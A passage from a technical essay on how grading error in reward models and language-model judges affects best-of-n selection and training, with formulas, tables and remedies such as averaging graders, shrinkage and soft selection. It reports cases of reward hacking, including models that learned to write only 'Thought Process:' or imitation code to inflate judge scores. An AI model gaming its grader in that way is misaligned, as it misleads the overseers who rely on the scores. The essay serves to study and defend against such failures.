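Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used much larger pools, with 10,000 responses to each problem and 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. They treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Correct answers had higher average scores under the six reward models they tested, but incorrect answers often had more variable scores. If both sets of scores are normal,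 the more variable set eventually wins, at around

n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

For example, if correct answers score 1.5 points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, incorrect answers catch up at about 90 candidates. This happens without a heavy tail because the error varies more for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

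Yano and colleagues take the wider spread as evidence that selection often goes wrong in practice, but the spread may come from incorrect answers with very low scores, which never win a best-of-n selection. Their accuracy curves are stronger evidence, because with real reward models accuracy often rose more slowly than with perfect selection, and in some cases it levelled off or fell.

All these measurements concern learned reward models, and the evidence on language-model judges is less direct. In the programming experiments by Reddy M and Karmakar, the weaker judge badly overrated at least one solution on 13% of the problems where solutions differed in quality. With at least 32 solutions per problem, the rate per solution could be well under 1%. A judge also hugely overrated the output of the system that learned to write only "Thought Process:". These cases show that very large errors occur,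 but not how the frequency of errors falls as their size increases, which is what the theorems depend on.

### Whether bounded rubric scores escape the problem

If a rubric awards 0 to 100 points and true quality lies on the same scale, no grading error can exceed 100 points, so the error can't be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. Training therefore can't raise the average grade much by changing only a small fraction of outputs. For example, if the average grade is 60, a system that starts writing a perfect-scoring memo one time in 200 and otherwise stays the same can raise its average by at most 0.2 points.

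A limited scale gives much less protection to best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. Compressing the faulty grader's scores into a 0-to-100 range needn't change that order. An error of 30 points is enough to get a worse answer selected if almost no accurate grade is as high as the inflated one.

Capping grades can make selection worse. Suppose the faulty grader reports every grade more than 5σ_V above average as exactly 5. Almost every memo with spurious points then gets the maximum grade, while only about four in a million other memos do. The organisation must choose at random among tied memos, so it can no longer pick the best of those with spurious points. The cap lowers the true gain from 0.83 to about 0.42 with 2,000 drafts and from 1.35 to about 0.02 with 10,000, so the gain no longer recovers as drafts are added.

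The result depends on which memos reach the maximum. Suppose one memo in 100 is excellent, and half of the excellent memos earn full marks. If one memo in 1,000 gets full marks by mistake, five out of six memos with full marks are excellent. If the rubric is so demanding that only 5% of excellent memos earn full marks, the proportion of full-mark memos that are excellent falls to one in three. Once there are enough memos for some to get full marks, generating more doesn't change the proportion.

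Yano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for scores that approach a shared upper limit without tying. In the long run, correct answers are selected if their highest scores approach the limit faster than incorrect answers' do. Mistaken full marks are therefore more dangerous on a hard rubric than on an easy one, although an easy rubric can't distinguish good memos from excellent ones.

Capping scores also discards information when real differences in value are very large. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where a few huge gains or losses can determine the total return. If its rewards were capped, the agent would have no incentive to make those gains larger or those losses smaller. Decision memos may have the same problem, since a rubric could give 100 both to a memo that saves an organisation from bankruptcy and to one that saves it a little money on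 stationery.

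## When grading error depends on quality

The heavy-tail theorems assume that grading error is independent of quality, so a reviewer is as likely to overrate an excellent memo by 15 points as a poor one. This can't be exactly true on a 0-to-100 rubric, because a memo with a true quality of 95 can't be overrated by 15 points. The assumption might still be a good approximation. When it isn't, hard selection can fail even with normally distributed errors, and can pick worse-than-average outputs.

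### The objection to independence

Critics of the theorems objected that a grader can be accurate on ordinary outputs and useless on unusual ones. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world full of smiling mannequins. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well, but a proposal skillfully written to manipulate her could get top marks whatever its merits. We could not estimate her error on that proposal from her record on ordinary ones, and the error would not behave like random noise.

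A more general version of the objection is that defining error as the grade minus true quality does not make it independent of quality. For example, if grades were unrelated to quality but had the same spread, the error would correlate at −0.71 with quality, because good memos would tend to get grades below their quality and poor memos grades above it.

Kwa and colleagues accepted that independence is a very strong assumption and probably the weakest part of their argument, but defended it as a simple model of a common situation. Some features of a plan, such as a solution to a real problem, raise its grade by making it better, while others, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone, raise it for no good reason. If the two kinds of feature vary independently, the grade is roughly quality plus independent error. They also argued that a feature that makes a reviewer hugely overrate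 a plan is probably specialised for that effect, and so is unlikely to change the plan's quality much. They said they chose independence to study the regressional effect by itself, and that they considered extremal Goodhart more important overall.

The reply works for features that an AI system can add without giving anything up. For example, a memo can open with a confident phrase and still contain a full analysis. The reply works less well when the feature replaces the analysis, as it did for the models that learned to write imitation code instead of reasoning. The substitution that inflated their grades also directly lowered the quality of their work.

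### Accurate grades for the best memos can make selection worse

Independence cannot be replaced by the weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of quality and always have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues gave a counterexample in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution. Memos within one standard deviation of the average receive normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other memos receive perfectly accurate grades.

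This grader's accuracy is 0.52, better than the 0.45 of a grader that makes errors of the same size on every memo. But its accuracy poorly predicts what happens when the organisation sets a high pass mark. Pass marks and qualities in the table are in units of σ_V above the average.

| Pass mark | Share of memos that pass | Average quality if only middling memos get errors | Average quality if every memo gets errors |
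|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.00004% | 0.57 | 2.09 |

The share that passes refers to the grader that makes errors only on middling memos. An organisation using this grader would lose more than half its gain by raising the pass mark from 1 to 4.

About three memos in 100,000 have a quality of 4 or more, so very few reach a pass mark of 4 on merit. Nearly all the memos that pass are middling ones with a large error in their favour. A memo of quality 3 needs one extra point to pass, which it would get 31% of the time if every memo were graded with error, but never if grades were perfectly accurate. When error is independent of quality, excellent memos do well partly because reviewers overrate them as often as other memos.

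As the pass mark rises, average quality approaches 1 rather than falling back to zero, as Kwa and colleagues expected it to. At extreme pass marks only middling memos pass, but a memo of quality 1 needs a smaller error than a memo of quality 0, and with normal error that difference eventually determines which of them passes. The recovery has no practical value, because average quality doesn't return to 0.74 until fewer than one memo in 10^15 passes. The counterexample therefore still supports their conclusion that the good results under thin-tailed error are fragile.

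### Normal errors that correlate with quality

Dependence doesn't always do such damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied the case where quality and error are jointly normal and have a covariance of c. For a high pass mark t, measured from the average grade, the average quality of the memos that pass lies above the pool average by about

t × (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c).

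The fraction is the slope of the line that breeders and personnel psychologists used, so the gain is still i · ρ · σ_V. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error, which guarantees a positive slope whatever the covariance between the two. Average quality among those that pass then grows without limit as the pass mark rises.

They conclude that a negative covariance improves the result and a positive one worsens it. That is correct for a fixed pass mark, but the opposite is true if the organisation keeps a fixed share of memos. The table shows both cases, in units of σ_V, for a grader whose errors have half the spread of true quality.

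| Correlation between error and quality | Expected quality of a memo graded 2 above average | Gain from keeping the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| +0.5 | 1.43 | 1.32 |

When the correlation between error and quality is −0.5, the grader underrates excellent memos and overrates poor ones by just enough to make each grade right on average, so the winner is not overrated. But this also brings the grades closer together, so the remaining noise can more easily change the memos' order, and the organisation selects slightly worse memos. At +0.5, the grader exaggerates real differences, which leads to the best selections even though the grades are the most inflated.

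Majka and El-Mhamdi call the jointly normal case "benign" because the average quality of passing memos keeps rising as the passing threshold t rises. The correlation between grade and quality among those memos still shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t, because of restriction of range.

### When maximising the grade minimises quality

Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a case in which the grader makes its largest errors on the worst outputs. True quality is never negative and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. In one version, every error is at least 1, and the chance that a memo of quality V gets an error above x is

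exp(−V(x² − 1)).

A memo of quality 1 has about one chance in 3,000 of an error above 3, while a memo of quality 0.1 has a 45% chance. Across all memos, the chance of an error above x is 1/x², so the error is heavy-tailed.

At a high pass mark, nearly every memo that passes does so because of a huge error, and huge errors occur mostly on memos of almost no quality. With a pass mark of 20, about one memo in 400 passes, and the average quality of passing memos is about 1/400. As the pass mark rises, this average approaches zero, the lowest possible value. If error were independent of quality, the average could not fall below the pool average of 1.

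In this family of examples, a lighter tail makes quality fall faster as the pass mark rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise this result, but it depends on comparing graders at the same pass mark. A lighter tail also means fewer memos pass. In the limit, the average quality of the passing memos roughly equals the share of memos that pass, whatever the weight of the tail. An organisation that keeps a fixed, very small share of its memos would therefore do about equally badly with either grader.

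The construction is artificial, but it proves what can happen when grading error depends on quality. A real grader would come close to it if scores were easiest to inflate for empty memos.

### The ceiling for a pass-or-fail grader

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a pass-or-fail grader's error can't be independent of quality, because when it errs it can only underrate a right answer or overrate a wrong one. Three numbers describe such a grader's results: the base rate p (the share of answers that are right), the true-positive rate τ (the share of right answers it accepts), and the false-positive rate f (the share of wrong answers it accepts).

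Suppose 20% of answers are right, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Of the 26 accepted answers, 18 are right, or 69%. In general,

share of accepted answers that are right = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

Sampling more answers doesn't raise this share. The grader treats all accepted answers alike, so the developer can only pick one at random, and each has a 69% chance of being right however many others the grader has accepted or rejected. More samples only make it more likely that the grader accepts something. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of ending up with a right answer after n samples is the ceiling, here 0.69, multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the chance that the grader accepts a single answer, here 0.26.

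| Answers sampled | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% |

The ceiling follows from the odds that an accepted answer is right, which are the odds before grading, p/(1 − p), multiplied by τ/f. Here that is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a 69% chance. Accepting every right answer would raise the ceiling only to 71%, while reducing the false-positive rate f from 10% to 1% would raise it to 96%. False acceptances matter little when they are rare and n is small. Iyengar shows that they lower the chance of success by at most n × f, so with ten samples a false-positive rate of 0.1% lowers it by at most one percentage point.

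The ceiling also depends on the difficulty of the task. With the same grader, it is 90% if half the answers are right and 16% if only 2% are. An answer that passes after many rejections is less trustworthy because the rejections suggest that the task is hard. Suppose half the tasks have a base rate of 50% and the other half a base rate of 2%. An answer accepted on the first attempt has a 76% chance of being right, but one accepted only on the tenth has a 17% chance. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this for mathematical problems and reports that false acceptances were more common when more attempts were needed. Developers who train a model on the answers that pass will get most of their mislabelled examples from the hardest problems.

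In one collection that Iyengar analysed, samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained a right answer to 98% of mathematics problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%. Grading errors were also far from random. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. On three sets of programming tasks, false-positive rates rose with the capability of the model that wrote the programs. A false-positive rate measured on a weak model's output may therefore be too low for a stronger one.

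### The contest between the best right and wrong answers

A grader that gives scores can do better than a pass-or-fail grader, because the developer can choose the accepted answer with the highest score. Iyengar proves that, as the number of samples grows, the chance that this answer is right approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

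Yano and colleagues use two comparisons to predict whether the highest-scored right answer will outscore the highest-scored wrong one. Accuracy rises from one sample to two if a random right answer outscores a random wrong answer more than half the time. If scores are normally distributed, this only requires right answers to have a higher average score. When n is very large, the highest score comes from the group with more variable scores, again assuming normal distributions. Each comparison can favor right or wrong answers, so there are four possible patterns.

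| Scores of right answers compared with wrong ones | Accuracy as n grows | Share of problems in real data |
|---|---|---|
| Higher on average, more variable | Rises | 18% |
| Higher on average, less variable | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Lower on average, more variable | Falls, then rises | 1% |
| Lower on average, less variable | Falls | 10% |

The last column classifies problems by the averages and variances of actual reward-model scores, not by whether accuracy really rose or fell.

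More variable scores win eventually because the highest of n normal scores is roughly the average plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The advantage of a higher average stays the same size as n grows, while the advantage of a larger standard deviation keeps growing. Let μ_c and σ_c be the average and standard deviation of the scores of right answers, and μ_w and σ_w those of wrong answers. The highest scores in the two groups are about level when

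μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the earlier formula for this turnover point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. Then n* = exp(1/0.18), or about 260. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.5, n* would be about 7, and if it were 1.1, n* would be about 5 × 10^21, which no developer would ever reach. Estimating n* well therefore requires a precise estimate of a small difference between two standard deviations.

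Accuracy starts to fall well before n*. In the example with a turnover point of 260, if half of all answers are right, accuracy peaks at about 71% with around 16 samples and drops to about 64% at 260. With 10,000 samples it is below the 50% expected from choosing at random. The decline starts early because right answers are most common, at 73%, among answers scoring about 2.4 points above the average wrong answer. Once the winning score is usually higher than that, increasing n further makes the winner less likely to be right. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the point where wrong answers catch up, not as the best number of samples.

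The wrong answers get the top scores here for much the same reason that middling memos beat excellent ones in the variance counterexample. Each group's errors are normally distributed, but the lower-quality group's errors vary more.

### What happened with real reward models

Yano and colleagues report detailed score statistics from their six reward models on three sets of mathematics responses, or 18 combinations of model and response set. Right answers had a higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had more variable scores in 16.

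The accuracy results are much milder than these figures, which alone would imply that large samples often do harm. The table covers the four reward models with published accuracy figures. Its last two columns include only the problems that Yano and colleagues classified as reward hacking, meaning that selection on the score eventually made the results worse.

| Reward model | All problems, 32 samples | All problems, 8,192 samples | Reward-hacking cases, 32 samples | Reward-hacking cases, 8,192 samples |
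|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Across all problems, each of these reward models kept improving up to 8,192 samples, even though 71% of problems had the combination of averages and variances that predicts an eventual fall. For many of those problems, the fall would probably begin only far beyond 8,192 samples.

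The shape of the distributions is another possible explanation. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail below the average than above it. Much of their extra variance therefore came from very low scores, and answers with such scores are never selected. Normal distributions also fitted poorly. For one Skywork model on one set of mathematics problems, the scores of wrong answers passed a test of fit to a normal distribution on only 23% of problems, compared with 43% for a skewed normal distribution.

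The steep falls in accuracy in the reward-hacking cases also need careful interpretation. If Yano and colleagues chose those problems because accuracy had fallen by the end, some of the fall results from that choice. And when a simulation draws 8,192 responses from a pool of 10,000, it usually selects the pool's top-scored response, so the result for each problem depends heavily on that one response. The figures show that selection can greatly reduce accuracy on particular problems while improving the average.

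### How to tell regressional from extremal failure

An organisation can check whether quality falls short of the grade by the amount that the regressional effect predicts. If ordinary memos average 60 in both grade and quality, and the slope of quality on grade is 0.5, memos with a grade of 100 should have an average quality of 80. Independent experts could assess a sample of these memos. An average near 80 would mean that the regression seen in ordinary memos accounts for the 20-point shortfall. An average of 65 would mean that the relationship between grade and quality in ordinary memos no longer holds at such high grades.

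The experts' assessment has to be separate from the grade. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) selected programs with the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks, then evaluated them with larger sets of tests. Using the same tests for both steps would have hidden the losses it found.

If true quality falls as selection gets stricter, that is clearer evidence that grading error depends on quality. It rules out independent normal error, as Gao and colleagues argued, but not heavy-tailed independent error. If selected outputs are worse on average than unselected ones, the error cannot be independent of quality, whatever its distribution.

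A falling correlation between grade and quality is much weaker evidence. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over a moving window. It treats a value near 1 as healthy and a drift towards 0 as a sign of Goodhart's law. But a reviewer with a reliability of 0.5 has a correlation of at most 0.71 even before training, and the correlation will fall further if training makes the outputs more alike, even while their quality rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign.

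The same study has a second measure that better separates the two failures. It estimates how fast the training reward rises relative to the true reward during the first tenth of training, then tracks departures from that ratio. Under purely regressional error the ratio stays constant, so the measure stays near zero even though the training reward overstates the improvement. This assumes that nothing has gone wrong in the first tenth.

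An organisation using reinforcement learning can also compare memos from before and after training that received the same grade. In the normal model, memos graded 85 are just as good after training as before if all the error is repeatable, and better if some of it is fresh noise. If the trained system's memos are worse at the same grade, the system has learned ways to earn points that the original system seldom used. This comparison needs enough high-graded memos from the original system, which may be hard to collect.

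Researchers define the two failures differently, which partly explains why the line between them is blurred. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a failure regressional when the correlation between the proxy and the goal weakens under optimisation, and extremal when further optimisation makes the outcome worse. Its example of a regressional failure is an AI system that is pushed hard to make code fast and produces fast code that nobody can maintain. Manheim and Garrabrant would more naturally call this extremal, since the relation between speed and good engineering has changed.

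Even with agreed definitions, some failures count as both regressional and extremal. When right and wrong answers compete for the top score, their score distributions and the share of right answers at each score stay the same no matter how many samples (n) the developer draws. Yet accuracy rises and then falls as n grows, which looks like an extremal failure to anyone who knows only the lower part of the score range. A developer with 10,000 scored answers to a problem could have seen the fall in advance, while one with 20 would have had to extrapolate. For best-of-n sampling, whether a failure counts as extremal therefore depends partly on how much of the score range the developer has already checked.

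## What raises the true gain: more graders, corrected scores and limits on selection

Choosing the best of 16 drafts gains 1.25σ_V with a single reviewer and would gain 1.77σ_V with a perfect one. An organisation can recover part of the difference by improving its grades, and it can limit the damage from very large errors by relying on the grades less. Most remedies work against only one kind of error, so the organisation needs some idea of which kind it has.

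### Averaging several graders

The most direct remedy for a noisy grade is to have several reviewers grade each memo and to use the average. Averaging leaves the reviewers' consensus unchanged. If their individual errors are independent, it also divides the error variance by the number of reviewers, k. The reliability of the average is therefore σ_T²/(σ_T² + σ_E²/k), which rearranges to

λ_k = kλ / (1 + (k − 1)λ).

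This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much lengthening a mental test raises its reliability. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.5, two together have 0.67 and four have 0.8. The highest possible accuracy rises from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.89, so each additional reviewer adds less.

Each repeated grading also takes time a reviewer could spend on another draft. Suppose the organisation has time for 64 gradings, the consensus equals true quality, and producing drafts takes no time or money. If n drafts receive k grades each, the expected gain is √λ_k · m(n) · σ_V. The table gives this gain in units of σ_V.

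| Drafts | Grades per draft | Gain at λ = 0.5 | Gain at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1.66 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

At a reliability of 0.5, grading 32 drafts twice gains the most, but only 2% more than grading 64 drafts once. At a reliability of 0.2, grading 16 drafts four times gains 19% more than grading 64 drafts once.

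Repeated grading looks better when drafts are expensive to write. If writing a draft costs as much as grading it, the same budget pays for 32 drafts graded once, with a gain of 1.46σ_V, or 21 drafts graded twice, with a gain of 1.54σ_V. The organisation can often do better by grading every draft once and regrading only the top scorers, because a second grade rarely turns a low-scoring draft into the winner.

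### When graders make the same mistakes

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the graders share. If the errors of any two graders correlate at c, then k graders are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones. However many graders the organisation adds, this number stays below 1/c.

For the reviewers who agreed at 0.75 because their errors correlated at 0.5, averaging any number of scores is less accurate than averaging the scores of two independent reviewers, so the average's accuracy can't exceed 0.82. An organisation that put their agreement of 0.75 into the Spearman–Brown formula would expect an accuracy of 0.96 from four of them, but would get only 0.78. Shared error also changes the best use of 64 gradings. Grading 64 drafts once each still gains 1.66σ_V, but grading 32 drafts twice each now gains only 1.56σ_V.

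Language-model judges share many of their mistakes. Nine leading judges were found to be worth about two independent votes, which would correspond to an error correlation of about 0.44 by the formula above. Iyengar measured how this affects voting, using verdicts from eight judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. He compared the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict from nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge.

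Voting strengthens whatever most judges already believe. A majority of nine random judges accepts a wrong answer 90% of the time if it fools 70% of all judges, but only 10% of the time if it fools 30%. Voting therefore lowers the ceiling on the true gain from a pass-or-fail grader exactly when it multiplies the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate.

On MATH-500, where most judges accept many of the same wrong answers, using nine calls raised acceptances of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%, and the share of problems solved changed by less than half a percentage point. On GPQA, nine calls cut acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

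A more elaborate way of combining graders also gave inconsistent results. Selecting by a score that pooled many weak graders gave a right answer for 86 to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when using the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the pooled score gave about 43%, worse than a single call to one judge.

An organisation can test on a small sample with known answers to find out whether to use its budget for more judge calls or more answers. When each judge call used as much of the budget as generating an answer, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best allocation on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one call scored 0.1 points below the best allocation on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below it on GPQA. Iyengar fitted a plan to a labelled sample of problems, and on other problems from both tasks it came within 0.1 points of the best allocation.

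*VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of shared error in a simulation. When each verdict had a 35% chance of being wrong and the errors were mostly separate, taking the majority of five verdicts raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong items) from 0.66 to 0.77. The gain fell to zero as the errors became fully shared. When each verdict had a 65% chance of being wrong, voting made the result worse because the majority was usually wrong.

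The simulation agrees with the theory, but the paper's measurements of real judges are harder to trust. For judges from different model families, the paper reports a kappa of 0.74 and disagreement on 43% of items. If both figures describe the same verdicts, they can't both be right, because kappa never exceeds the share of items on which two judges agree.

### Shrinking grades towards the average

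In the 1920s, the psychologist Truman Kelley published a formula for estimating a person's true score from a test score. For the memos, it is

estimated quality = λ × grade + (1 − λ) × average grade.

This is the straight-line estimate that gave Memo A an expected quality of 72.5, and it depends on the same assumptions.

Smith and Winkler recommended a more general version to correct the optimizer's curse. The decision maker starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for an option's value before anyone has estimated it. The decision maker then uses Bayes's rule to combine the prior with the estimate, and ranks options by the resulting expected values. If the prior and the assumed errors are correct, the top-ranked option is worth its expected value on average, however many options were compared, because the calculation already accounts for the tendency of high estimates to contain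 favourable errors.

When every memo's grade is equally reliable, Kelley's formula pulls all the grades towards the same average by the same proportion, so the order of the memos stays the same and Memo A still wins. The organisation gets a better forecast of Memo A's true quality, which helps it decide whether to use the memo or hire a consultant instead, but it doesn't get a better memo.

Correcting grades for reliability can change how the memos rank when some grades are less reliable than others. Suppose a random half of the memos go to careful reviewers with a reliability of 0.8 and the rest to hasty reviewers with a reliability of 0.2. The hasty reviewers' grades are twice as spread out, so they supply most of the very high grades. If the organisation keeps the top tenth by raw grade, 86% of those memos come from the hasty reviewers, and the gain in true quality is 0.86σ_V. If it first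 multiplies each grade's distance from the mean by the reviewer's reliability, 86% come from the careful reviewers and the gain rises to 1.28σ_V, without any regrading.

Shrinking scores toward each source's average can also change the order of memos when the sources differ in quality. If one AI system's memos average 50 and another's average 70, and each system has a memo graded 80, then with a grade reliability of 0.5 the estimates for those two memos are 65 and 75.

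### Whether one can "just use Bayes"

In principle, applying Bayes's rule eliminates Goodhart problems. A decision maker who knew the exact distributions of quality and error would know the expected quality at every grade, even where it levels off or falls as grades rise. Choosing the memo with the highest expected quality would then be the best possible use of the grades.

In practice, estimates of a memo's quality at high grades depend on assumptions about the tails, and ordinary data contain little information about them. Suppose quality is normal, reliability is 0.5, and a memo's grade is 4σ_V above average. If grading error is normal, the memo's expected quality is 2.0σ_V above average. If the error follows a Laplace distribution with the same variance, the expected quality is only 1.4σ_V above average, and still higher grades hardly raise it. In a test of 200 memos, the organisation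 would expect about 0.5 memos with a grade at least that high under normal error and about one under Laplace error, so it could hardly tell the two distributions apart.

Bayes's rule does help someone who allows for large errors. The faulty grader described earlier adds 10σ_V to one memo in 1,000 and is otherwise very accurate. If it gives a memo a grade 12σ_V above average, someone who assumes only ordinary errors would estimate the memo's quality at 9.6σ_V above average. Someone who had allowed even a small chance of such a fault would conclude that it had almost certainly occurred, subtract 10σ_V from the grade, and estimate the quality at 1.6σ_V above average.

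This works because the fault has a known size and no ordinary memo could plausibly earn that grade. When the choice is between a truly extraordinary memo and an error of unknown size, the answer depends largely on the prior. An organisation can guard against this by checking whether the same memo is selected under several plausible tails.

Reddy M and Karmakar recalibrated a language-model judge's scores for programs by fitting a curve from the scores to the results of running the programs, with the condition that a higher score never mapped to a lower value. On new problems, the curve reduced the average error by 30%, but it couldn't improve best-of-n selection because it kept the order of the scores. The judge's scores were too low on average, so the correction raised them, including those that were already too high. Among the most overrated programs, the average excess rose from 0.52 to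 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Drawing fewer candidates

If hard selection lowers true quality, an organisation can choose from fewer drafts. With the faulty grader, choosing among 140 drafts instead of 2,000 raises the true gain from 0.83σ_V to 2.04σ_V and costs far less.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers per problem, and a reward model chose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers and fell to 71.5% at 512, so stopping at the peak would have left accuracy almost eight points higher. But a developer needs problems with known solutions to find the peak, and the best number of answers to generate may differ for the next task.

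For pass-or-fail graders, Iyengar tested a stopping rule that ends sampling at the first accepted answer, since further accepted answers are no more likely to be right. On competitive programming problems, this achieved about the same success as a fixed number of samples while using 5 to 25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on problems that still had no accepted answer raised success by an average of 0.56 percentage points. The rule doesn't fix false acceptances, where the grader passes a wrong answer.

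Yano and colleagues proposed a rule for when to stop sampling answers for a reward model to choose from. It is based on n*, the number of candidates at which the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one. After at least 32 answers, the method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the right answers, so it doesn't need an answer key. If the lower group's scores vary more, the method estimates n* and stops once it has sampled at least that many answers. It was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n on problems where choosing from more candidates lowered accuracy, but it didn't improve accuracy on the others.

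The rule can fail because the higher-scoring group may not be the correct answers, especially on problems where the reward model is badly mistaken. Accuracy also usually peaks well before n*, so stopping at n* avoids only the later part of the decline.

### Choosing less strictly

Soft best-of-n sampling draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(b × score). At b = 0, every candidate has the same chance, and as b grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always keeps the candidate with the highest score.

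If errors are well behaved, soft selection lowers average quality. For the eight memos, the exponential weights from the training example give an average quality of 66.5, while taking only Memo A gives 70. Soft selection is useful only as protection when the highest scores may be badly wrong.

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on how far ordinary and soft best-of-n can fall short of the best possible output. The limit for ordinary best-of-n depends on the grader's largest error on any output. The limit for soft best-of-n depends on a weighted average of the squared errors, which can be much smaller, plus a term that falls as b rises. For some graders, soft best-of-n with an intermediate b therefore has the better guarantee, though a smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller.

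They also tested the method on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, with up to 256 candidates and a language-model judge providing the gold score. With a strong reward model, selection raised the harmlessness score considerably, up to about 0.8 on a normalised scale. With a weak one, ordinary best-of-n eventually lowered the score, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. But both effects were small, since all the weak model's results lay between about 0.48 and 0.52.

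Aminian and colleagues first converted scores to percentiles, which matters because on the original scale a bonus of 10σ_V could give a faulty memo nearly all the probability of being selected. On percentiles from 0 to 1, no memo's score can be far above that of the next best. With many candidates, soft best-of-n then behaves much like taking the best of b drafts. For the faulty grader and 2,000 drafts, setting b to 100 would gain about 2.0σ_V instead of 0.83σ_V. Best-of-100 would gain just as much with a twentieth of the drafts, so soft best-of-n is most attractive when the drafts already exist.

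### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Smaller n and soft selection treat all high scores as equally unreliable. Yu and colleagues instead lowered the scores of answers unlike those the language model usually writes, because they expected the reward model to be least reliable on them. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from that answer's score.

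They trained the network on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K and two other problem sets. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy by almost ten points on GSM8K. But the method in the last row, which selects the most typical answer without using the reward model's score, did nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding odd answers. Avoiding them is valuable when the reward model is as poor as this one, but these results don't show how much the penalty would add to a good grader.

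The method can't catch flaws in outputs that look ordinary, and it may reject an excellent memo for being original. An organisation that wants original memos would have to set the penalty carefully. Yu and colleagues found that the setting mattered, since a weak penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by only about one point.

### Clipping the grade

Clipping, or capping, the grades made best-of-n selection worse with the faulty grader, because it created ties at the top.

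Training uses the size of the grades as well as their order, so clipping can help a lot in training. Suppose a developer trains with the exponential rule on the faulty grader's scores and allows a KL divergence of 1.9 nats. Without clipping, the true gain is about 0.62σ_V, because most of the divergence comes from making faulty memos more common. Clipping scores at 3σ_V above average, or about 89 points for the memos, raises the true gain to about 1.63σ_V. Training on scores from a grader without the fault would give a true gain of 1.75σ_V.

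A cap at 5σ_V above average is too high to improve on having no cap, since a faulty memo still outscores almost every good one. But a very low cap would stop the system from learning what separates good memos from excellent ones.

### A penalty that limits the damage

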